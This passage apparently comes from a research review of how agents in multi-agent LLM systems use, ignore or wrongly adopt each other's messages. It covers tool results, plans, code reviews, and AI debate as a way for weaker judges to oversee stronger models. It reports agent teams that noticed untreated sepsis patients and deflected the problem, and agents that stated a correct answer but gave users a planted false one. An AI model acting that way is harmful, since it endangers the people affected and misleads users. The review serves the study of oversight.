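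p = l / (g + l).

On BIRD, removing wrong messages gained 10.9 points and removing right ones lost 20.7, so the break-even precision is 20.7/31.6, or about 66%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the gain was 1.7 points and the loss was 25.4, so the break-even precision is about 94%. The gain was small because the recipient could rarely answer those questions without the message either.

Gong and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector. Its precision was 91.8% on BIRD, and withholding the flagged messages raised accuracy from 40.0% to 46.0%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where the sender was wrong only 13% of the time, precision was 35.0% and accuracy fell from 74.2% to 73.0%. A better sender makes wrong messages rarer, which makes it harder for a detector to reach the precision it needs.

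### Masking one kind of content

Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, masked parts of messages rather than whole messages. They ran five kinds of three-agent system on maths, general questions and code. GPT-4o labelled each passage of the messages as an answer, reasoning, verification, a reference to another agent's work, or a statement that the answer had not changed. Chun and Ahmed then reran the systems with all passages of one kind masked. As a control, they masked random text of the same average length, which usually changed accuracy by about a point or less.

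Masking answers often helped. In a chain of agents without assigned roles, it raised accuracy on maths by a reported 17 points with both models tested. This fits the finding that recipients copy wrong answers, although the study did not test whether copying was the cause. The effect of masking reasoning depended on the system. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on maths, accuracy rose by 18.12 points in the chain without roles and fell by 18.63 points in a chain with roles.

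Some reported effect sizes are hard to believe. In one coding condition, masking statements that the answer was unchanged reportedly added 70.42 points to a baseline of 34.88%, which would put accuracy above 100%. Such statements appeared in fewer than 1% of that system's messages. The figures may be relative changes or cover only the affected questions. A simpler count of samples that went from right to wrong is more plausible. Masking reasoning had this effect on 5.7% of all samples, more than masking any other kind of content.

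Chun and Ahmed also tried requiring agents to include reasoning, verification and references, with up to three retries. This recovered roughly half to three quarters of the answers that masking had made wrong, depending on the model and task. Since they applied this requirement only to failures, some of the recovery may come from trying again.

### Removing the sender

Removing an agent shows what the team loses without it, but not which of its messages mattered. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed members from teams of GPT-5.4 agents on four benchmarks covering planning, office work, research and programming. In teams with a coordinator, removal made the coordinator look most important, partly because the system could not function without one. When the researchers kept every role and replaced one agent's model, importance looked more evenly spread across the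 team.

Removing one agent at a time can also miss agents that duplicate each other. Suppose two reviewers catch the same bugs, and a coding team succeeds 70% of the time with either or both of them but 50% with neither. Removing either reviewer alone changes nothing, so each appears useless. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over all the orders in which agents could join the team. Each reviewer adds 20 points if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its value is

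½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 points.

Lu and colleagues saw this pattern in their office-work benchmark, where two agents had the same role. Removing one agent at a time gave most agents a score near zero, while Shapley values included their contributions to smaller teams. Both figures are valid, but a builder can use the removal score only to decide whether to drop one reviewer. Deciding whether to have reviewers at all requires a test that removes both.

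To avoid rerunning the team without one of its agents, some researchers ask a language model to estimate what would have happened. On the planning benchmark, these estimates disagreed with reruns in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because the model predicted success and the team failed. More capable models were not consistently more accurate.

Removing an agent can lead to the opposite conclusion from replacing it. In a medical consulting team, giving three agents a different model raised the team's ethics score by 4 points without reducing its diagnostic accuracy, while removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a contribution depends on the order of the work and on who reuses whose messages, as well as on which agents are present.

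### Errors that travel down a chain

In longer pipelines, a fact may pass through several agents before anyone acts on it. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had agents relay a brief containing twelve invented facts through six handoffs. Each agent saw only the previous message and had to restate all of it in one of five formats, ranging from free prose to JSON. DeepSeek-V4-Flash preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. The much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B preserved 61.2% to 81.7%, depending on the format.

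To see what happens to an error, Zeng ran the small model's chains for three handoffs, changed one person's name in the third message, and continued each chain both with and without the change. The two branches had the same history, so the comparison isolates the effect of the edit. The wrong name remained three handoffs later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The correct name survived about as often in the unedited branches, so the agents passed on false information about as reliably as true information.

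The other eleven facts showed no detectable damage, but the test cannot rule out losses of up to 13 points in free prose. These agents also could not have noticed the error, because nothing else in the brief implied the correct name. Gong and colleagues studied the more worrying case, in which the recipient had the evidence to correct the sender but often didn't.

### Lost and altered messages

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages in pipelines working on 100 tasks, including website administration, online shopping and software repair. They dropped, delayed, truncated or corrupted messages, or replaced them with outdated ones, and 15,882 of these faults reached their targets. Each targeted message was a request for work, a tool result, or the evidence that a worker passed on for checking.

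In the sequential pipeline, a worker's evidence reached the final decision-maker only through a verifier. In the Flat version, the decision-maker also received a copy directly. Among tasks that succeeded when there was no fault, faults made the sequential pipeline fail at least 96.5% of the time with each of the three models tested, while the Flat version failed between 36.8% and 61.6% of the time.

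The same loss had very different effects at different points. These are the success rates for DeepSeek V4 Flash on website-administration tasks that it completed when nothing went wrong:

| Lost message | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Request for work | 90.7% | 87.0% |
| Tool result | 72.2% | 75.9% |
| Worker's evidence | 0.0% | 94.4% |

An agent that lost a tool result could often query the website again. The researchers traced 110 runs with such a loss in pipelines without the extra path. In 82 of them the agent later received another table of results, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. Once the worker had finished, no agent queried the website again, so lost evidence could reach the decision-maker only by the direct route.

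In some of these tasks, a run could fail for lack of supporting evidence even if its answer was right. In one example, a message lost three required pieces of evidence, but the verifier accepted it and the final answer matched the expected one, and the run still counted as a failure. The success rates therefore partly measure whether evidence arrived, not whether its absence changed an agent's decision.

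Verifiers often let partial messages through. Of the failures with complete records that were caused by partial messages, 76.2% produced no immediate warning. When a message disappeared entirely at the same point, the pipeline always registered a problem.

### Tool results as messages

A tool result enters an agent's context much as a message from another agent does, and experimenters can replace it in the same way. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, changed the relevant part of a result to something plausible but false. They tested 14 models with web search, a code executor, and a sub-agent that summarised documents:

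| Source of the false result | Adopted in the final answer | Adopted when the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column corresponds to the overrides in the handoff experiment. Its rates are higher, but the false results were designed to be plausible, whereas the senders in the handoff experiment made their own mistakes. Agents also adopted 12.6% of search results that gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. When a sub-agent reported on a long document, agents adopted its false claims 94.7% of the time.

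Agents often made more tool calls after a false result, and some questioned it in their reasoning or even stated the correct answer before giving the user the false one. An experimenter who counted extra checking as a response would conclude that the agent had handled the error well. Models adopted false calculations much more often when a tool call returned them than when the user supplied the same numbers, but the source made little or no difference for search results and sub-agent reports.

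Agents can also fail to use correct results. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) changed patients' records behind a retrieval tool and tested whether the agents' answers changed appropriately. All six models retrieved the same information, but the best scored only 27.3% for its responses. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran a chemistry simulator whose reports could be very long. Agents given a table of contents instead of the full report computed the correct value about as often, but gave it as their answer less often.

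A log may not show that a tool ran, because agents sometimes report results from tools they never used. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) therefore checks the values in an agent's answer against the recorded calls. To trace a failure, *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, reruns everything after it, and looks for replacements that make the run succeed. Such a test also needs reruns with the original step in place for comparison.

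### Plans and code reviews

Fewer experiments replace plans. The largest, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Other runs removed, added or reordered steps in the plan, repeated the plan every five steps, or omitted it.

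Agents fixed fewer bugs without the plan, and periodic reminders improved results. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Removing a step reduced success even for agents that usually skipped it, so a plan can influence an agent that does not appear to follow it. An agent that carries out every step, however, may have done much the same without instructions, because agents without a plan fell back on habits from training that partly matched the standard plan. These plans came from the system's designers, and agents may treat a plan from another agent differently.

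*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) looked at plans that agents wrote for themselves. When agents used a general-purpose plan-then-act method, only 22% to 45% of runs kept the structure of the declared plan. These figures measure compliance rather than influence, because the study did not swap one plan for another.

Controlled tests of whether a coding agent acts on another agent's review are even rarer. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) collected 54,791 review comments written by coding agents, but it measured how often human developers resolved them. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) comes closer. It gives the same coding agent the same flawed patch with reviews from different automated tools, then runs tests on each revised patch. Because only the review differs, the comparison can show that one tool's comments lead to better code than another's.

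Crediting the content of a review with a fix would also take runs with no review and with a review of some other patch.

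## How often messages are ignored, and where they fail

Published rates of ignored messages range from under 2% to well over half, largely because researchers count different things. For example, the coding agent might never read the reviewer's objection about leap years, read it without replying, reply without changing the code, or change the code and leave the bug in place. An observer could call the objection ignored in all four cases, but the rate for one case is little help in estimating the others.

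The rate of ignored messages also depends on the denominator, which may be all messages, all runs, failed runs, or all the faults that annotators found. Like other measures taken from logs, these counts cannot establish that a message had no influence. A low rate is not always good, because recipients at handoffs sometimes gave up correct answers to follow a wrong message.

### Messages without a reply

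Missing replies are the easiest to count. On Moltbook, 65.6% of the posts that Feng and colleagues collected drew no comments. But 57.2% of all the posts were machine-readable entries in a token-trading scheme, which hardly need replies, so the figure may be a poor measure of how often posts meant for discussion go unanswered. An agent may also have read a post and voted on it without commenting.

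Requests for information give a cleaner count because they call for a reply. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested eight models from 2025 in teams of ten identical agents. Each agent needed pieces of information that others held, and sending them carried no penalty. Every agent was instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Truthful replies ranged from 45.4% of requests for GPT-5-mini to 108.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose agents also sent pieces nobody had requested.

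To find where the exchange broke down, the researchers automated one side of it at a time. The last three columns show completed tasks as a share of what perfectly cooperating agents would complete:

| Model | Response rate | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 60.1% | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
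| o3-mini | 94.6% | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |

Teams of o3 agents and teams of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents had similar response rates but opposite problems. The o3 agents did almost perfectly when a program answered every request for them, so their weakness was in replying. The Gemini agents replied well when the program made the requests, but they were poor at requesting what they needed and submitting finished work.

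The o3-mini agents answered nearly every request in ordinary runs, but their output fell by two thirds when the program made the requests instead. Yadav and colleagues attribute the drop to agents withholding or delaying information. The extra requests may also have overwhelmed them.

### Counting ignored input and corrections

Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures in 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks into 14 types, one of which is "ignored other agent's input". *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) gives its share as 1.9%. The 14 shares add up to about 100%, so this appears to be a share of all the failures found, not the share of transcripts in which one agent ignored another.

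Human experts agreed closely on 15 of the transcripts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The language model that did the large-scale labelling reached 0.77 against the experts. These overall figures are weak evidence of agreement on such a rare label, because an annotator who never used a label that fits 2% of cases would still be right about it 98% of the time. The boundaries between labels also matter, because an agent that accepts an objection and then submits the same code might be counted as a mismatch between reasoning and action, a type with a share of 13.2%.

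Later studies use the same labels but calculate percentages from different totals. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) found coordination failures in 67.8% of conversations before training and 62.0% after. These figures aren't directly comparable with Meiklejohn's list, where the same group of labels makes up about 32% of the total, because one conversation can contain several failures. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) covers only failed runs by agents that could consult a stronger model. Ignored input was one of the most common errors on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and much rarer on a second benchmark, τ²-bench.

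Pitre and colleagues looked for ignored corrections in failed debates. Of their 7,300 runs, 3,543 failed, and they labelled the 3,211 failures that had more than one round of debate. In 494 of these (15.4%), the agents did not incorporate a useful correction or warning that came up in the debate. In 697 (21.7%), the group kept a wrong framing because it ignored a correction or adopted it too weakly. A debate can have both labels, so the combined share is between 21.7% and 37.1%. The 494 debates are 6.8% of all runs, but that figure leaves out any corrections that agents ignored in debates they got right.

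GPT-5.4-nano did most of the labelling. Three people also labelled 200 of the debates, and on average 73% of the detailed labels they used were shared. The automatic labels scored 0.84 out of 1 against the agreed human labels, which is good enough for rough comparisons.

The labels are less reliable for comparing failures with successes. Problems with recovering from errors appeared in 94% of failed debates and 37% of successful ones. Part of that gap may come from the labelling prompts, because the one for failures was worded as if something had gone wrong, while the one for successes left out the outcome. Comparisons among the failures avoid that problem. Groups that agreed too early went on to ignore a correction 16.5% of the time, 1.62 times the rate in comparable debates. Team size, assigned roles, a supervisor and the choice of model had no detectable effect on how often groups ignored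 corrections.

### Problems that no agent takes up

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) use "ignored" for an agent that notices a harm and does nothing about it, whether or not anyone sent a message. They compared single agents with teams of nine on two programming tasks, using five Claude models and about 30 runs for each model and team design. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch 95% of cases and stay within a budget. No program could do both, so the results show which goal the agents gave up.

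In the basic team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, and the agents could not message each other directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program and noticed that it left sick patients untreated. It also recorded whether an agent that noticed tried to fix the problem, left it to a colleague or explained it away. It had to support every label with a quotation.

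Teams were less likely than single agents to test the program or notice the harm, and more likely to ignore or deflect a harm they had noticed. They did worse even though one agent out of nine was enough for the team to get credit.

Single agents' programs caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams' programs. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and attempted fixes, the difference shrank to 3.9 points. In the other task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12.4 points to 10.4, so most of that gap has another explanation. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the sepsis result does not prove that neglecting them caused the gap.

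The team designs were assigned at random. Letting the agents talk did not reliably raise scores. On the sepsis task, a group chat raised the score by 54.2 points for Claude Mythos Preview and lowered it by 2.8 for Opus 4.6. Putting one coder in charge of safety raised the average score by 26.4 points. A written safety specification, which the manager shared with the coders, added 15.2 points, although teams tested the program and noticed harm no more often with it than without it. The specification seems to have made the coders' decisions more cautious. An observer who counted only tests and fixes would have concluded that the teams ignored it.

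### Whether the Moltbook studies conflict

Li and colleagues asked whether agents on Moltbook adapt to the society around them. They found no sign that votes or commenting changed the content of later posts. They also posted questions asking which agents were influential, and the replies did not converge on an answer.

Feng and colleagues reported that agents respond to upvotes and that hostility spreads. They had GPT-5.1-nano mark every post and comment that was openly antagonistic towards another agent. Under hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. After a hostile early comment, the share rose from 11.1% to 25.9%. However, a divisive topic could make both a post and its comments hostile without either affecting the other. The researchers checked their labelling model against posts from the token-trading scheme, which tests whether it can recognise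 the scheme but not hostility.

The findings on hostility do not contradict those of Li and colleagues, because an agent can answer an insult in kind and then go back to posting about its usual subjects. The two studies come closer to conflicting over upvotes, although an agent could post more after a success without changing the subject. Li and colleagues have the stronger case on whether votes change what agents write, because of their comparison with shuffled votes.

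Li and colleagues' result may not apply to most agents. Their analysis uses the 20 posts before and the 20 posts after a comment, so it includes only agents with at least 40 posts. The agents in Feng and colleagues' data averaged seven. Li and colleagues also found that the most active agents changed least over time.

### Finding the stage that failed

A count of ignored messages doesn't show what to repair. On HiddenBench, a benchmark that divides the facts needed for a decision among several agents, groups of models reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for one agent that had all the facts. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) cites this gap and separates three requirements that a group may fail to meet. The message format must be able to carry the necessary information (sufficiency), the sender must pick out the relevant facts (selection), and the recipient must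 use them correctly (utilisation).

Their example of an insufficient format concerns a customer's order. One agent knows which of two connectors the customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. Each type is equally likely in both cases, and the two are independent. Each agent reports its honest estimate of the probability that they match:

| Ordered | Delivered | First agent's estimate | Second agent's estimate | Match? |
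|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| A | B | 50% | 50% | No |
| B | A | 50% | 50% | No |
| B | B | 50% | 50% | Yes |

The agent that sees an order for A knows that the company delivered A half the time, and the other agent is in the same position. Both estimates are correct, but they are the same in all four cases, so a recipient can't learn anything from them. If the agents sent the connector types instead, a recipient could be certain of the answer.

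Chu and Shen measure what a format loses with

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U).

Y is the correct answer, S is what all the agents know, U is their private facts, P is the exact probabilities that those facts imply, and H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains. For the connectors, Δ is ln 2 − 0 ≈ 0.693, so the reports lose all the information that the private facts give about the correct answer.

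Probabilities can sometimes work well as a message format. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not, and three agents each read a different independent sensor that is right 70% of the time. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent reports a 70% probability, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the odds gives 343 to 27, or 92.7%, the same probability someone would calculate from all three readings. If the agents also share some evidence, every report includes it, so the calculation has to count it only once.

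The researchers tested a longer version of the connector task in which the product also had to meet requirements for capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications to a final model gave 60 out of 60. Always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as combining the probabilities, because 46 of the 64 possible combinations (about 72%) are incompatible under the task's rules. Both Qwen models in the test reported their probabilities exactly, so the errors came from the message format.

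To study how agents choose what to send, Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a table showing which codes require a repair. With a limit of 64 tokens, 74 of 100 answers were correct when the agent with the table didn't know the code and sent as many rows as would fit. All 100 were correct when the other agent first told it the code. Qwen3.5-27B did worse when it chose the rows itself than when the rule was to send as many as would fit. It sent 4.9 rows on average, although seven would fit, and the needed row arrived in 19 cases instead of 29.

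A sender's instructions can lead it to leave out necessary facts. When Qwen agents discussed the product orders, the first speaker needed to send three facts. All three would have fitted within its limit, but its instructions advised sending at most two. With the 27B model, the temperature requirement was missing from 40 of 60 discussions. In all seven cases that the model answered wrongly, a necessary fact was missing, and the same model answered those cases correctly when it had all the necessary facts.

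To test utilisation, the researchers compressed a table of 1,024 entries so that all of it reached the recipient. With the same prompts, Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 questions correctly when limited to 4,096 reasoning tokens and all 25 when limited to 32,768. The recipient had all the information in both conditions, so the three errors came from how it used that information. Three errors are too few to estimate how often this happens.

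Final scores can hide which stage failed. Gemma-4-E4B answered 35 of 50 table questions correctly when one agent was supposed to send the code first, and 37 when the other agent sent rows without knowing the code. In the first setup, the code was missing from 32 of the 50 exchanges, so the similar scores don't show that sending it is useless. In the 16 exchanges where both the code and the right row arrived, every answer was correct.

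The same checks apply to the coding team. A reviewer that can only return a score from 1 to 10 cannot describe the leap-year bug, so it needs a different format. If it can write freely but comments only on variable names, it has selected the wrong facts. If its message explains the bug and the coding agent still submits the same draft, the experimenter can put the explanation directly into the task description. If the agent then fixes the bug, the problem is probably how it treats reviews; otherwise, it probably can't use the information.

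Chu and Shen could check each stage because they built the tasks and knew which facts were necessary. In ordinary work, people often have to judge each stage from transcripts, and they may disagree. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) also divides failed collaborations into stages. When experts judged whether agents had properly stated and confirmed the facts they were working from, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.398.

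## Whether a judge's verdict depends on the debate

A judge may approve a wrong answer even after a debater correctly explains its flaw. The tests used on other recipients can show how often this happens.

### A listening test for judges

In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, the judge picks the winner by following an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The proposal depends on the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty may be each debater's best strategy. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, both would then try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. A judge whose verdict doesn't depend on the debaters' statements would remove this incentive to tell the truth.

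An experimenter can test a judge by keeping the question and the proposed answers fixed and varying how much of the debate the judge reads:

| What the judge reads | Compare with | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| The answers, with no transcript | The same input again | Random variation in the verdict |
| One debater's arguments | No transcript | The effect of one-sided argument |
| Both openings | No transcript | The effect of the opening arguments |
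| The full debate | Both openings | The effect of the rebuttals |

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) found that AI judges sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates, so this test needs the repeat run too. It also needs runs in which the judge reads only one side, done once for each debater, because a judge that agrees with whichever side it reads would look accurate if it read only the honest debater.

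Up to 2024, debate mainly helped when the debaters could see evidence that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews these results. Many of the experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), human debaters could quote from a text that judges had only limited access to, and judges did better with debate than with a single consultant. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported similar gains with language models as debaters. The advantage shrank when judges could read the text themselves, so some of it probably came from debaters passing on evidence. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weaker judges on mathematics, coding and logic without hiding a text, and found little or no gain over consultancy.

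### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Elasky and colleagues studied debates in which the judge can see the whole task. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, which is the same model in another role, reads it and says whether it agrees. Both then speak for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Consultancy is the same but without the critic. Unlike the original debate proposal, this game is not zero-sum, because neither debater has to defend a position it rejects and both can win.

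The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. Hidden tests or an exact match with the right grid determined whether a solution was correct. Since most solutions were correct, a judge that approved everything would have had a respectable accuracy. The researchers therefore used a score called macro-F1. If a judge approves *a* correct solutions, rejects *b* wrong ones and makes *e* errors, its score is

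½ × [ 2a / (2a + e) + 2b / (2b + e) ].

If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, approving all of them gives 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because *b* is zero.

The table gives the gains in macro-F1, multiplied by 100, and how often the judge reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals:

| Debater and judge | Task | Full debate over consultancy | Critic's opening over answer alone | Same verdict without rebuttals |
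|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 86.6% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges. For the other two, the 95% intervals include zero and rule out gains over consultancy of more than about 4 points.

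Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate reduced these wrongful approvals by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while wrongful rejections changed by less than 3 points. Consultancy often led judges to approve more wrong solutions. When Opus 4.5 read the proposer's defence of its solution, 39 of 119 verdicts changed from rejection to approval and three changed from approval to rejection. Wrongful rejections fell from 21.0% to 2.5% of verdicts, but wrongful approvals rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. The one-sided argument therefore made this judge more willing to approve both correct and wrong solutions.

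A longer transcript doesn't seem to explain the gain from debate. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution. This made no detectable difference to the Qwen3.5-35B judge and lowered the Qwen3-4B judge's score by 5.6 points.

Where debate helped, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw only the openings or the full debate. The critic's opening had already changed many verdicts, so judges weren't ignoring the debate, but the rebuttals rarely changed verdicts further. The few differences could be random, since the study reports no repeat verdicts on identical transcripts.

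With the Qwen3-4B judge, the rebuttals turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections. That split is far too uneven to be chance, yet the error rate fell by only 0.2 points. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the rebuttals had no effect on this judge's verdicts. Rebuttals may also matter more in other settings. Kenton and colleagues found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that extra rounds helped more during training when the judge was weaker.

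### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims, for example by tracing the code on the critic's counterexample, rather than simply trust them.

In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic had no useful advantage over the judge. It scored slightly below the judge in the gpt-oss pair and only 0.7 points above it in the smaller Qwen pair. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairs, so this difference can't explain why debate helped only three judges.

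To study checking, the researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own verification:

| Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Openings only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
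| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The gpt-oss judge verified 67% to 82% of these verdicts when there was no critic, but only 16% to 31% when there was one. It seems to have verified less because a critic was present. No person checked these labels, and the figures don't cover incorrect verdicts. But a drop from 82% to 16% is much larger than the sampling error of 10 to 13 points, and a reviewer that was equally lenient in every condition could not have caused it.

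One programming problem provides an example of useful checking by a judge. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of connected nodes, so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a requested total. For *n* nodes, the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. On its own, the Qwen3.5-35B judge tried the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked out the minimum again and tested a case that neither debater had tried. It requested a total of 3 with three nodes, where the minimum is 5, and saw that the program wrongly accepted it.

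Five pairs are too few to establish the two conditions. Both conditions held in the three pairs where debate helped, and neither held in the two where it didn't, so the results can't show whether each one is necessary. For example, debate may fail when the critic is no more accurate than the judge, even if the judge checks everything. The pairs also differed in general ability and in the tasks they worked on. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis for these reasons.

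A further experiment gives better support for the first condition. The researchers gave the same programming debates to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B. It scored 0.805 with consultancy, compared with 0.692 for the original judge, but the two judges' scores with debate were almost the same (0.837 and 0.833). The gain from debate therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, which suggests that a critic helps less when the judge can spot the errors itself.

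The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and to find a concrete failing input before rejecting a solution. Without these and similar instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did much better with consultancy and about the same with debate, so the gain from debate halved from 14 points to 7.3. Part of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that made the judge worse at evaluating a solution without a critic.

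### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people in five experiments. People saw one true and one false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror molecules. They chose one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had to defend its assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

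In the main debate experiment, which included only 92 of the 507 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one and four did the reverse, a net gain of 16.3 points (95% interval about 7 to 26).

Consultancy changed people's answers without making them more accurate. Of 80 people, 34 (42.5%) changed their answers, compared with 25% in the debate experiment. Sixteen of these changes were corrections and 18 were new errors, so accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. These results are consistent with people often believing whatever the consultant told them, since the consultant argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

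None of the experiments asked people the same question again without showing them any arguments. People in the debate experiment started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so guessing again would probably have raised their score. It can't easily explain the whole result, though, because 19 of the 23 people who changed their answers corrected a mistake, and guessing would be expected to produce only about 13 or 14 corrections. Thinking again could still explain part of the result, since a second look at the two statements may help people notice which is more plausible. The consultancy experiment doesn't show whether it did, because the consultant may have undone any benefit of thinking again.

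Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing the question. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 people who later talked to other people, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105 who later talked to language models. Across all three groups, accuracy rose by 10.2 points, with an interval from about 5 to 16. The evidence that people improve after reading a debate is stronger than the 92 judgments alone suggest, but the average improvement is probably smaller than 16 points.

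Language models gave mixed results as judges. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers had not told them to hold any particular belief:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.40% | 62.80% |
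| Gemma-3-4B | 72.30% | 47.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.20% | 58.60% |

After correction for multiple tests, only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. Most of the models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so a debate could add little.

The lack of a control is a bigger problem for the models than for the people, because the models' prompt changed between the first and second answers. The first prompt required only an answer and a confidence score. The published prompt for the second answer included the judge's earlier answer and instructions to reason step by step and not to rely on general knowledge. Step-by-step reasoning could have raised GPT-5.2's accuracy even without a debate. The instruction not to rely on general knowledge could have lowered a model's accuracy on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, whatever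 the debaters wrote. A proper control would use the second prompt without the debate.

In another experiment, Carro and colleagues instructed judges to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy hardly changed after the debate, from 51.5% to 52.5%, because opposite changes nearly cancelled out. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5% when the assigned belief was true, and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when it was false. The judge may have used the debate to find support for its assigned belief, or it may just have followed the instruction more closely the second time.

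### Three failures and how to detect them

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which considers models as legal decision-makers, points out that a judge is bad if they never change their mind or if they always agree with the latest or most convincing speaker. In a debate between AI systems, a judge may ignore the arguments, repeat them without checking them, or be moved by the worse one. All three can produce the same poor accuracy, so detecting each one takes a different test.

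An experimenter can test whether a judge ignores the arguments by replacing them with arguments from another debate and checking whether the verdict changes more often than it does between identical runs. The most informative cases are those where the judge is wrong without the debate and a debater offers a sound correction, because a judge that is already right has no reason to change its verdict.

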